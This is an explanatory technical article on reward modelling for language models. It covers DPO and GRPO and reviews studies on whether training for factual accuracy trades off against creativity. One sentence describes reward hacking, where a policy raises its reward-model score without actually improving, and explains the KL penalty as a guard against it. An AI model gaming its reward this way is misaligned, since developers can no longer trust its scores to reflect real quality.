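# Rewarding factuality and creativity in language model training: multi-objective reward models and their trade-offs

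## How reward models train a language model, and what factuality and creativity mean

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots and other text generators after pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. A model that has only been pretrained just continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one large pretrained model is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about Florida's governor, an internet gambling law and the numbering of calendar years. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. Much of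 that further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the result depends heavily on what the score measures. Factual accuracy and creativity are two things people want it to measure, often in the same model.

Suppose a user asks for a page about the day Ada Lovelace met Charles Babbage. One good answer is a short biography that dates the meeting to June 1833, when Lovelace was seventeen, and goes on to describe the notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine that she published ten years later. Another is a short story in which snow has cut off Babbage's workshop, a brass wheel jams, and Lovelace frees it with a hairpin. A teacher preparing a history lesson wants the biography, and the editor of a fiction magazine wants the story. A reward model that is given only the request and the answer has to give each answer a single score, and whichever scores higher, the ranking is wrong for one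 of them. A better reward model could not detect a defect in either answer, because the right ranking depends on what the page is for, which the user didn't state.

### From comparisons to a score

In the usual recipe, as Lambert describes it, developers first teach the pretrained model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy. It is a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

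The human data come mostly as preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that the rater preferred. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A comparison is not yet a score, though. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference in reward:

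$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. To fit the reward model, developers attach a small layer that outputs one number to a language model, then minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when the rejected answer does, so the fitting mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward.

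If 70% of raters prefer the biography of the two pages about Lovelace, the best-fitting difference between their scores is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85 points. If the raters split evenly, the difference is zero, the same as for two equally dull biographies. The difference reflects the size of the majority but not why the raters split.

A generative reward model is a language model that receives grading instructions, writes some reasoning and then gives a verdict. Lambert reports that these models tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on reward model benchmarks, but that many developers use them to produce preference data because human labels are expensive.

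### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to push the policy toward whatever scores highest. That plan goes wrong because the reward model is only reliable on answers resembling the ones it learned from. Far from them, a high score may mean very little, and a policy can raise its score without getting any better, a failure known as reward hacking. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

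$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the policy has not changed. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes change. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps some diversity in the output and helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. This matters a good deal for creative work.

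This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The new probability is proportional to the old one times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. As an example, we can treat all biographies of Lovelace as one answer and all stories as another, with a starting model that writes a biography 80% of the time. If the story's reward is one point higher, then $\beta = 1$ raises the share of stories from 20% to 40%, and $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 65%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same one-point lead raises it to 99.98%, so the model almost never writes a biography.

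When the rewards tie, the formula leaves the shares at 80 and 20, so if raters are evenly split, the starting model's probabilities determine which answer is more common. The formula also only reweights what the starting model already produces. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, and a kind of answer that the starting model produces one time in a million needs a reward about $13.8\beta$ higher to become as likely as one that it produces nearly always. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it is clear enough that rare ideas need more reward than common ones to end up equally likely.

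Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it sums over every possible answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets around this by running the solution backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

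$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_c) - h(y_r)\big), \qquad h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest steps on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The method uses no separate reward model, and its basic version doesn't sample new answers during training. The policy learns directly from a fixed set of labelled pairs, so it absorbs whatever criteria the raters used.

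Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the explicit reward and samples as it goes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it for mathematics, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used it to train the company's reasoning models. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, 64 in the mathematics work, and the reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group:

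$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, with a limit on the size of each step and a KL penalty in the loss. The group mean replaces a second large network that older methods train just to predict the expected reward. However, dividing by the standard deviation can make small score differences count as much as large ones. Scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do scores of 3.9, 4, 4 and 4.1. If the reward model's scores for four stories differ only by noise, GRPO amplifies that noise into a full-strength signal. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division, but this weakens the training signal on hard prompts where only one or two answers succeed. The method does not depend on what the reward measures. *Creative Priming*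 (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) trained several systems for creative output with GRPO and varied only the definition of $r_i$.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is truth about the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a supplied text, such as a document to summarize. An answer can easily have one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games were *according to the document* and answers "Paris", it is right about the world but unfaithful to its source.

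*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) puts the distinction into formulas. Let $a$ be an answer, $R$ a reference text and $c$ a single claim in the answer, and let 1 mean that the answer counts as a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = 1 \iff R \not\models c \;\text{ for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = 1 \iff R \models \neg c, \text{ or } c \text{ is checkable and false, for at least one claim } c \text{ in } a$$

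The faithfulness test fails an answer if the reference does not support some claim in it. The factuality test fails an answer only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if the claim is checkable and false. If an encyclopedia entry on Lovelace omits her parents and a model correctly adds that her father was the poet Byron, the answer passes the factuality test but fails the faithfulness test. A developer who trains on faithfulness labels, believing they measure truth, will therefore penalize the model for adding true facts that the reference omits. Both tests apply to the whole answer, so an answer with a correct date and a wrong address still fails. The factuality formula also depends on a trustworthy reference, so with the Mars document as $R$, it would fail "Paris" too.

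The word "hallucination" has a narrow and a broad use. Bang and colleagues reserve it for output that conflicts with the input or the training data. By their definition, a model with old training data that names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host city is wrong but not hallucinating. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for output that conflicts with world knowledge, the prompt or earlier text. The broad use is more practical for a factuality reward, because an error in a biography misleads the reader even if it came from the training data. In this sense, a hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported.

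The phrase "presented as fact" matters in that definition because it excludes fiction. The snowbound workshop is checkable and false, since the meeting took place in June, so the short story fails under the formula for $y_{\text{fact}}$, even though it never asserts that it snowed. A factuality reward that checks every sentence, whether or not the text asserts it, will treat fiction as error.

### Creativity, and three things that share the name

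Psychologists mostly define a creative product as one that is original and also useful or effective for its context. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) takes this "bipartite" definition from the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger. Originality alone is not enough, since "high novelty without fit is noise", as the marketing study *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) puts it, and a polished answer that restates the usual idea is not creative either. Novelty also depends on what an idea is compared with. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to whoever produced them from ideas that are new in all of human history. Albalak and colleagues use the first, weaker standard because they can test it against a record of the model's earlier answers, while nobody can search everything people have ever thought.

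Another distinction, from the psychologist J. P. Guilford, is between convergent thinking, which finds the correct or best answer to a problem, and divergent thinking, which produces many varied and novel answers to an open one. Guilford's Alternative Uses Task measures divergent thinking by asking people to list as many uses of a common object as they can in a limited time. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) applies both terms to language models. On programming problems, its convergent score is the share of solutions that work and respect all the constraints, and its divergent score is the share of techniques in a solution that no human solution in the dataset uses. On stories, the divergent score counts distinct short word sequences. So "divergent creativity" means departure from human practice in programming and unrepetitive wording in stories,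 and a method could easily raise one without changing the other.

Much of the confusion about trading accuracy against creativity comes from treating three things as one. Invented content has no basis in fact, like the hairpin and the jammed wheel. An unusual idea is one that few other answers to the same prompt contain. Variety is how much several answers to one prompt differ in meaning.

Invention, surprise and variety can each occur without the others. A story in which Lovelace and Babbage talk by candlelight until dawn is invented but clichéd. A biography that approaches their meeting through the punched cards of the silk-weaving loom can surprise its reader and still be true in every line. If the policy writes that biography every time, a user who asks for ten drafts gets the same idea in all of them. *Creativity Benchmark* treats variety as a requirement on the model because a model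 can produce one striking answer and still be a weak creative partner. Albalak and colleagues call a system creative only if its answers are individually creative and differ from one another.

Of the three meanings of creativity (invention, unusual ideas and variety), only invention concerns truth by definition, and it becomes a problem only when the text presents it as fact. Experiments are needed to show whether training for accuracy reduces unusual ideas or variety in practice.

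### Several scores instead of one

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that an ordinary reward model represents the preferences of an average rater. Using a generative judge instead does not by itself change this. Lambert reprints the instructions from an early chat benchmark, in which the judge is told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then to output A, B or a tie, with no separate scores for accuracy and creativity.

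Reward modelling becomes multi-objective when each quality keeps its own score, so that the reward is a vector:

$$\mathbf{r}(x,y) = \big(r_{\text{fact}}(x,y),\; r_{\text{creat}}(x,y)\big)$$

Developers can still train each entry the same way. One group of raters marks which of two answers has fewer errors, another marks which has the better and more original idea, and developers fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each set of labels. The sets need not cover the same answers, which helps because preference data for different objectives are generally in separate datasets, as Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Developers can also base an entry on direct annotations of errors. Zhou and colleagues used a question-answering dataset with labels for relevance, factuality and completeness alongside an overall preference.

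Suppose the biography of Lovelace scores $(2.0,\ 0.5)$ and the story $(-1.0,\ 1.5)$. Neither scores higher on both measures, so the vectors do not rank them, which is correct for a request with no stated purpose. Training still requires a choice between them, usually made by using weights to combine each vector into one number. Gupta and colleagues, who give factuality versus creativity as an example of conflicting preferences, point out that common training methods fix this balance, so a policy trained on one scalar reward needs further tuning to serve a user who wants different weights. With separate scores, the teacher and the magazine editor can at least use the same two reward models and disagree only about the weights. Variety is harder to include in the vector because it is a property of a set of answers, and $\mathbf{r}(x,y)$ scores one answer at a time.

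## Checking whether factuality and creativity conflict

A developer who expects factuality and creativity to conflict will plan to give up some of one for the other, which is unnecessary if they don't conflict. The claim that they conflict can mean three different things, and the right response depends on which of them is true.

A conflict within an answer means that the answer can become more original only by becoming less true. If that held for biographies of Lovelace, a draft that opens with the silk-weaving loom would tend to contain more errors than one that opens with her birth. A conflict across prompts means that a change which improves a model's stories also adds errors to its biographies, even though no single answer has to be both inventive and accurate. A side effect of a method is narrower, and means that one way of reducing errors makes the stories duller while another way does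 not.

The developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for originality only when the two conflict within a single answer. If they conflict across prompts, the developer can try to separate the two kinds of prompt, for instance with rewards that depend on the prompt. If the conflict is a side effect of the training method, the developer has reason to look for a better method.

### The argument from temperature

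The usual argument for a conflict starts from how language models choose their words. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call creativity and factuality "fundamentally at odds" in text generation. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$, and the program that runs the model draws one at random with probability

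$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls the randomness. Near zero, the program always takes the top token (greedy decoding). A high temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. According to Mohsin and colleagues, temperatures of 0.1 to 0.5 give accurate but repetitive text, while 1.0 to 2.0 gives varied text with frequent hallucinations.

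Suppose a model is naming the year in which Lovelace met Babbage, and at $T = 1$ it gives 80% to 1833, which is correct, and 10% each to 1832 and 1834. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the correct year to 97%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 59%. Now suppose the model is choosing what cuts off Babbage's workshop in a story, with 80% for snow and 10% each for a flood and a fire. Raising the temperature to 2 again lowers the top choice to 59% and raises the other two to 21% each, but here the extra randomness only adds variety. If the model had put its 80% on 1834 in the first example, greedy decoding would give the wrong year every time, while sampling at a higher temperature would at least produce 1833 occasionally.

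Mohsin and colleagues accept much of this. They separate uncertainty caused by missing knowledge from the openness of a prompt with many good continuations, and consider high randomness desirable in the second case. But they argue that a model has no explicit mechanism for telling the two cases apart, so a fixed temperature has to serve both. This creates a fairly mild conflict across prompts, since a developer who knows what a request is for can set the temperature to suit it.

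They also state the trade-off as an equation, in which $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy, $\mathcal{C}$ is creativity, $\alpha$ is a positive weight and $\kappa$ is the model's total capacity:

$$\mathcal{A} + \alpha\,\mathcal{C} = \kappa \quad\Rightarrow\quad d\mathcal{A} = -\alpha\, d\mathcal{C}$$

The equation implies that any gain in creativity reduces accuracy, but the equation is an assumption, and differentiating it only restates that assumption. If capacity is only an upper limit, the equals sign becomes $\le$, and a model below its limit can improve on both. A larger $\kappa$ would also allow gains on both, and there is old evidence that this happens.

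In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) gave pretrained models an opening sentence and compared the continuations with Wikipedia. Their error rate is the share of named people, places and other entities in a continuation that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Their diversity score is based on the number of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations. When they increased model size from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, the error rate under top-p sampling fell from 64% to 33%, and diversity stayed at 0.90.

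For a fixed model, however, the choice of decoding method did involve a trade-off, and Lee and colleagues designed a method to soften it. They reasoned that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot be false yet, but "a Lutheran minister" can make it false. Factual-nucleus sampling therefore shrinks the pool of allowed tokens as each sentence proceeds:

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

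Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ is the decay rate and $\omega$ is the floor. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the value starts at 0.9, reaches the floor at the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 when the next sentence begins.

They then tried changing the training as well. They put the title of the Wikipedia article in front of each sentence, so that a sentence beginning with "He" kept its subject, and they trained the model only on the later part of each sentence. These are their results for true opening sentences:

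| Model and decoding | Entity errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Same model, top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Same model, factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Same model after factual training, top-p 0.9 | 31.6% | 0.81 | 1.4% |
| 530 billion parameters, top-p 0.9 | 33.3% | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Same model after factual training, top-p 0.9 | 18.3% | 0.68 | 0.1% |

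Factual-nucleus sampling comes close to the accuracy of greedy decoding with eleven times its diversity. Training helped more, leaving the smaller model with fewer errors than it had made under greedy decoding before training and nearly all of its diversity. The larger model lost more diversity, and Lee and colleagues still concluded that a trade-off exists. Their measures are somewhat biased toward showing one, because the error rate penalizes true details that the article omits. They also measure diversity in wording, which need not mean diversity in ideas. Still, the conflict they found depended on the decoding method, and better training reduced it.

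More recent tests of temperature have found smaller effects than the argument implies. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents at temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases. But for most models, higher temperatures reduced fabrication, meaning specific answers to questions about people or details that the documents never mention. In six models examined more closely, temperature changed accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst of the 35 models was 72 points. The test measures faithfulness to a supplied text, so it provides little evidence about factual recall. It also covers temperatures only up to 1, where Mohsin and colleagues expect problems to start.

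*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) cites an experiment by Renze and Guven that found no significant effect on accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1.6. It also cites Peeperkorn and colleagues, who found that higher temperatures add variation without necessarily adding meaningful novelty. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 slightly reduced both defective hallucinations (from 5.0% to 4.5% in one model) and hallucinations that the benchmark counts as creative (from 13.4% to 12.4% in another). *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that temperatures between 1.0 and 2.0 barely change which models rank highest on the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for words as unrelated in meaning as possible. Temperature has only a weak effect on factuality and creativity, so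 varying it can't show whether they conflict.

### Original and accurate in the same answer

Finding a conflict between factuality and creativity within an answer requires scoring the same text for both. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark named Whiteboard. It gave 79 models the same 80 prompts, such as writing a story that stays within a sheet of facts or improvising a repair with a fixed set of tools. Each answer received a score for one of seven kinds of imagination and for two to four of nine kinds of hallucination, chosen because that type of task tends to cause them. Tang and colleagues then checked whether models that scored high on one kind of imagination also scored high on a given kind of hallucination.

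Tang and colleagues mostly found the reverse. Of 189 correlations, 23 passed all their statistical tests, and 22 of those were negative. For example, models that told more novel stories from a fact sheet tended to add fewer unsupported details, with a correlation of −0.60. They also analyzed each of the 55 prompts on which scores varied enough, and the overall link between imagination and hallucination was negative on every one.

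They call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination, which is more than the data support. Their scoring gives credit for novelty only if the prompt permits it, so a model that fabricates loses imagination points by design. One of their three versions of the scores even subtracts part of the hallucination score from the imagination score, which would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated. When human raters judged the same answers without these formulas, the correlation was only −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the automatic scores. The automatic figure shrinks to −0.09 after an adjustment for general ability, though the 22 separate correlations persist after the same adjustment. Overall, there is decent evidence that more imaginative answers do not contain more unsupported claims, but only weak evidence that they contain fewer.

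Whiteboard compares answers from different models, and each model answered each prompt only once. A developer choosing among ten drafts from one model therefore can't learn from it whether the most original draft is also likely to be the least reliable. That could be true even if better models are both more original and more reliable.

### Changing a model from the inside

The strongest evidence for a trade-off comes from Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*. They altered the internal computation of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the altered models on stories and trivia.

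Two writing tasks measured creativity. In one, the model receives three words, such as *petrol*, *diesel* and *pump*, and writes up to five sentences that avoid the obvious plot. The score, called surprise, is based on the average distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences. In the other, the model revises a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result. Accuracy was the share of short answers that matched a reference answer, on 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

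Both models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position. Glazer and colleagues switched off one component at a time by replacing its output with its average output (mean ablation). Each component was either an attention head or a quarter of an MLP block, because removing a whole MLP block damaged the text too much. They ranked the components by how much creativity fell without them, combined the rankings from the two writing tasks, and kept the top ten for each model.

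Then they switched off those components, again one at a time, while the models answered questions. For comparison, they did the same with 200 randomly chosen components. For several of the top ten, this improved accuracy far more than it typically did for the random components. With one of them off, Qwen changed its answer for the host of the 2006 football World Cup from Italy to Germany, which is correct. The answers stayed about the same length, and the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, so general damage to the models is an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

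However, Glazer and colleagues report gains only for the top-ten components that stood out from the random ones. Their lists of example corrections cover four components in Llama and five in Qwen. So many out of ten would rarely land in the far tail by chance, so the effect is probably real for these components. It is less clear whether components that support creativity generally harm accuracy, because that depends on the average over all ten. Comparing against random components is also a lenient test, since a randomly chosen component may do very little. A stricter test would use components equally important for an unrelated skill.

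Some of the corrections change the form of an answer more than its accuracy. When asked in which decade the New Model Army was created, Qwen first answered "1645", and with one attention head off it answered "1640s". When asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, its answer changed from "clothing" to "skirt". The original answers are true but don't match the reference answers.

In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues steered the models. They asked for stories from 50 sets of three words, once with the creative instructions and once with plain ones, and averaged the internal activations $h$ over each story. The difference between the two averages gives a creativity direction $v$, which they added back at every generated token with a strength $\alpha$:

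$$v = \mathbb{E}_{\text{creative}}[\bar h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{plain}}[\bar h], \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Steering away from creativity, with $\alpha = -2$, raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 50.2% to 54.2% in the first model and from 45.0% to 50.0% in the second, and surprise fell by about a quarter in both. Steering toward creativity, with $\alpha = 2$, lowered accuracy to 44.0% in the first and 33.8% in the second, and surprise rose by 12% and 5%. The same direction also worked beyond stories, raising Llama's score on the Alternative Uses Task from 19.3 to 28.6.

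This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing and both scores changed. But in the model that started at 45.0% accuracy, a strength of $\alpha = 1$ lowered accuracy by 7.5 points and also slightly lowered surprise. A loss of accuracy with no gain in creativity looks more like damage than a trade-off. The surprise score may also be a flawed measure of creativity. Glazer and colleagues cite work showing that it tracks expert judgments of creativity, but a story that jumps from subject to subject would also score high, and pushing a model toward changing the subject would hurt its short answers too.

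The third piece of evidence is geometric. Glazer and colleagues built a hallucination direction from 500 trivia questions, using the difference between activations for wrong and right answers. They compared it with the creativity direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The result was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. As a control, they used a sentiment direction, from negative to positive film reviews:

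| Pair of directions | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity and hallucination | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Creativity and sentiment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Hallucination and sentiment | −0.39 | −0.13 |

Glazer and colleagues describe the sentiment figures as "near zero or negative" and conclude that the creativity–hallucination link is specific. That conclusion holds for Llama but not for Qwen, where the figure is negative only because the sentiment direction was defined as running from negative to positive. Reversing it gives +0.46. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine very close to zero, so in Qwen the supposedly unrelated sentiment direction overlaps a good deal with creativity, and some of the 0.74 may come from whatever causes that overlap. Uncertainty could also be a shared factor. A hard trivia question and an open-ended story prompt both leave many continuations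 plausible, and the creativity and hallucination directions could both partly reflect that.

The three experiments show a conflict across prompts in two mid-sized models. They didn't test for a conflict within a single answer, since nobody checked the stories for false claims or wanted original answers to the trivia questions. Glazer and colleagues describe the trade-off as structural, but they applied each change to every prompt alike. They suggest that a model could separate creative and factual modes through routing, context or a different training objective. They also note that they didn't test larger models, longer answers or other kinds of creativity.

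Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, tried to separate the two abilities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Their method pairs creative instructions, such as "Surprise me", with contrasting ones, such as "Be precise". For each set, it scores each weight's contribution by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of the signal passing through it. It then scales up the weights that rank near the top for the creative instructions but not for the others.

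Across six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, this raised DAT scores by up to 14 percentile points on the human scale. In a study with 720 participants, it also made suggested uses for everyday objects more original and more surprising, though less useful. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, fell by an average of 3.13 percentage points.

To see whether they could avoid that loss, Schapiro and colleagues also excluded every weight that ranked near the top for a sample of MMLU questions, which roughly halved the number of weights they changed. The exam score should have recovered if creativity and knowledge used different weights, but it fell by another 0.71 points, while the DAT score rose slightly. They conclude that the two abilities are entangled in the weights.

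The result partly supports Glazer and colleagues, because another way of altering a model for all prompts at once also increased creativity but worsened performance on factual questions. It is weaker evidence that the two abilities are inseparable. Excluding the weights that supposedly matter for MMLU made the MMLU score worse, as you would expect if the measure of importance were poor, and Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that the entanglement may be an artifact of their measure. Scaling up an equally large random set of weights would show how much of the loss comes from disturbing the model at all.

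### Methods with opposite side effects

Banerjee and colleagues applied three methods that reduce hallucination to models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that the effect on creativity differed by method. They had more or less expected all three to reduce creativity, as they should if reducing hallucination necessarily made models less creative.

Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that would test it, answer those questions and then revise the draft. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) changes how the model picks each token. It subtracts an early layer's scores from the final layer's, which favours tokens whose scores rise between the two layers. Retrieval finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

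The table shows the changes in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method. For the programming tasks, divergent creativity again means techniques that no human solution uses, and for the stories it means distinct word sequences.

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% (Llama 1B); +2% to +4% (Llama 8B, Qwen-coder 7B); −3% to +2% (Mistral 7B) | +5% to +8% (Llama 1B and 8B); about +2% (Mistral 7B) |
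| DoLa | −2.5% to −1% (Llama 1B); −1% to −0.5% (Llama 8B and 70B, Qwen-coder 7B); −2.5% to +3% (Mistral 7B) | About −8% (Llama 1B); −3% to −2% (Llama 8B, Mistral 7B) |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3%, with no consistent direction | Not tested |

Convergent creativity, which on the programming tasks requires a working solution, hardly changed under any of the methods. The side effects on creativity depend on the method, which is evidence against the idea that reducing errors always reduces creativity.

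Banerjee and colleagues' results don't refute a conflict between factuality and creativity, because they report no hallucination scores of their own. They relied on earlier work for the claim that the methods reduce errors, so their results can't show how much each method improved accuracy on these tasks, or whether it did at all. Stories also contain few facts to verify, so Chain of Verification may have increased variety of wording simply by making the model reconsider its draft. The experiment does not isolate which of the method's steps matters. The neutral result for retrieval can be explained by the collection, which held coding tutorials and documentation, a poor match for competition problems written as short stories. DoLa's losses on programming are so small that only its story results are reasonable evidence of harm.

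Banerjee and colleagues offer an explanation for DoLa that fits with the work of Glazer and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to predict whether it was about to produce a divergent solution, and the early layers, which DoLa subtracts, predicted this best. When they amplified the five layers most associated with creativity and suppressed the five least associated, divergent creativity rose without a loss of convergent creativity. In the programming tasks, both scores come from the same program, so a solution can become more unusual and still work. But working code doesn't show that a model's statements are true, and they did not test whether the change adds factual errors.

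In these studies, direct changes to a model's internal computation through ablation, steering and scaled weights mostly moved accuracy and creativity in opposite directions. DoLa, which also changes internal computation, lowered creativity. Chain of Verification, which adds a round of checking without changing the network, did not lower creativity. This pattern comes from only a few methods, but it gives developers a reason to try checking before altering the model.

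### What to test before assuming a trade-off

None of these experiments trained a model on both a factuality reward and a creativity reward, so developers have to test their own models. To look for a conflict within an answer, a developer needs prompts that call for both qualities, such as a request for a true account of Lovelace's life from an unusual angle. The model writes perhaps twenty drafts for each prompt. One group of raters judges how original each draft is, and a separate check counts its false claims. Keeping the judgments separate avoids the built-in link in Whiteboard's scores. If the more original drafts have no more errors than others with a similar number of claims, the developer can look for drafts that do well on both without giving up much of either.

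To test for a conflict across prompts, the developer measures accuracy on factual questions and originality on story prompts before and after training on the factuality reward, sampling several stories per prompt to detect any loss of variety. Preference training can reduce variety whatever the reward is, so the developer also trains another copy of the model for just as long on an unrelated reward, such as politeness, as a control. If that copy's stories become equally alike, the factuality reward is not the cause of the lost variety.

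Detecting a small change in accuracy requires many questions. For a model that gets about half its answers right, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 500 questions, so a two-point drop could easily be noise. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

If accuracy and originality both change, the developer should try at least one other way of reducing errors, run each method at several strengths, and compare the stories at equal accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared decoding methods in a similar way, and a single setting of top-p would have made the trade-off look worse than it was. The developer should also repeat the comparison with the purpose of each request stated in the prompt and the temperature set to match. If the stories regain their originality, the model needs better information about what the user wants, and the developer doesn't have to accept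 more errors in the biographies.

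## Building a reward for factual accuracy

A general rating of quality makes a poor factuality reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to get higher scores from another language model that rated its answers from 0 to 10. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. Correcting a factual error in one sample answer raised its score by only 0.1 points.

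A reward for accuracy therefore needs its own check against evidence. For long answers, developers choose prompts that ask for facts, split each answer into claims, search for evidence on each claim, decide whether the evidence supports it, and compute a reward from how many claims are supported.

### From an answer to a list of checked claims

The choice of prompts matters because the checker would count fiction as error. The FLAME method therefore separates prompts that ask for facts from those that don't. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a language model to pick factual requests out of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried the same but got many low-quality prompts, so they showed a model examples of real user requests and fact-seeking questions and had it write 7,000 new prompts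 that resembled both.

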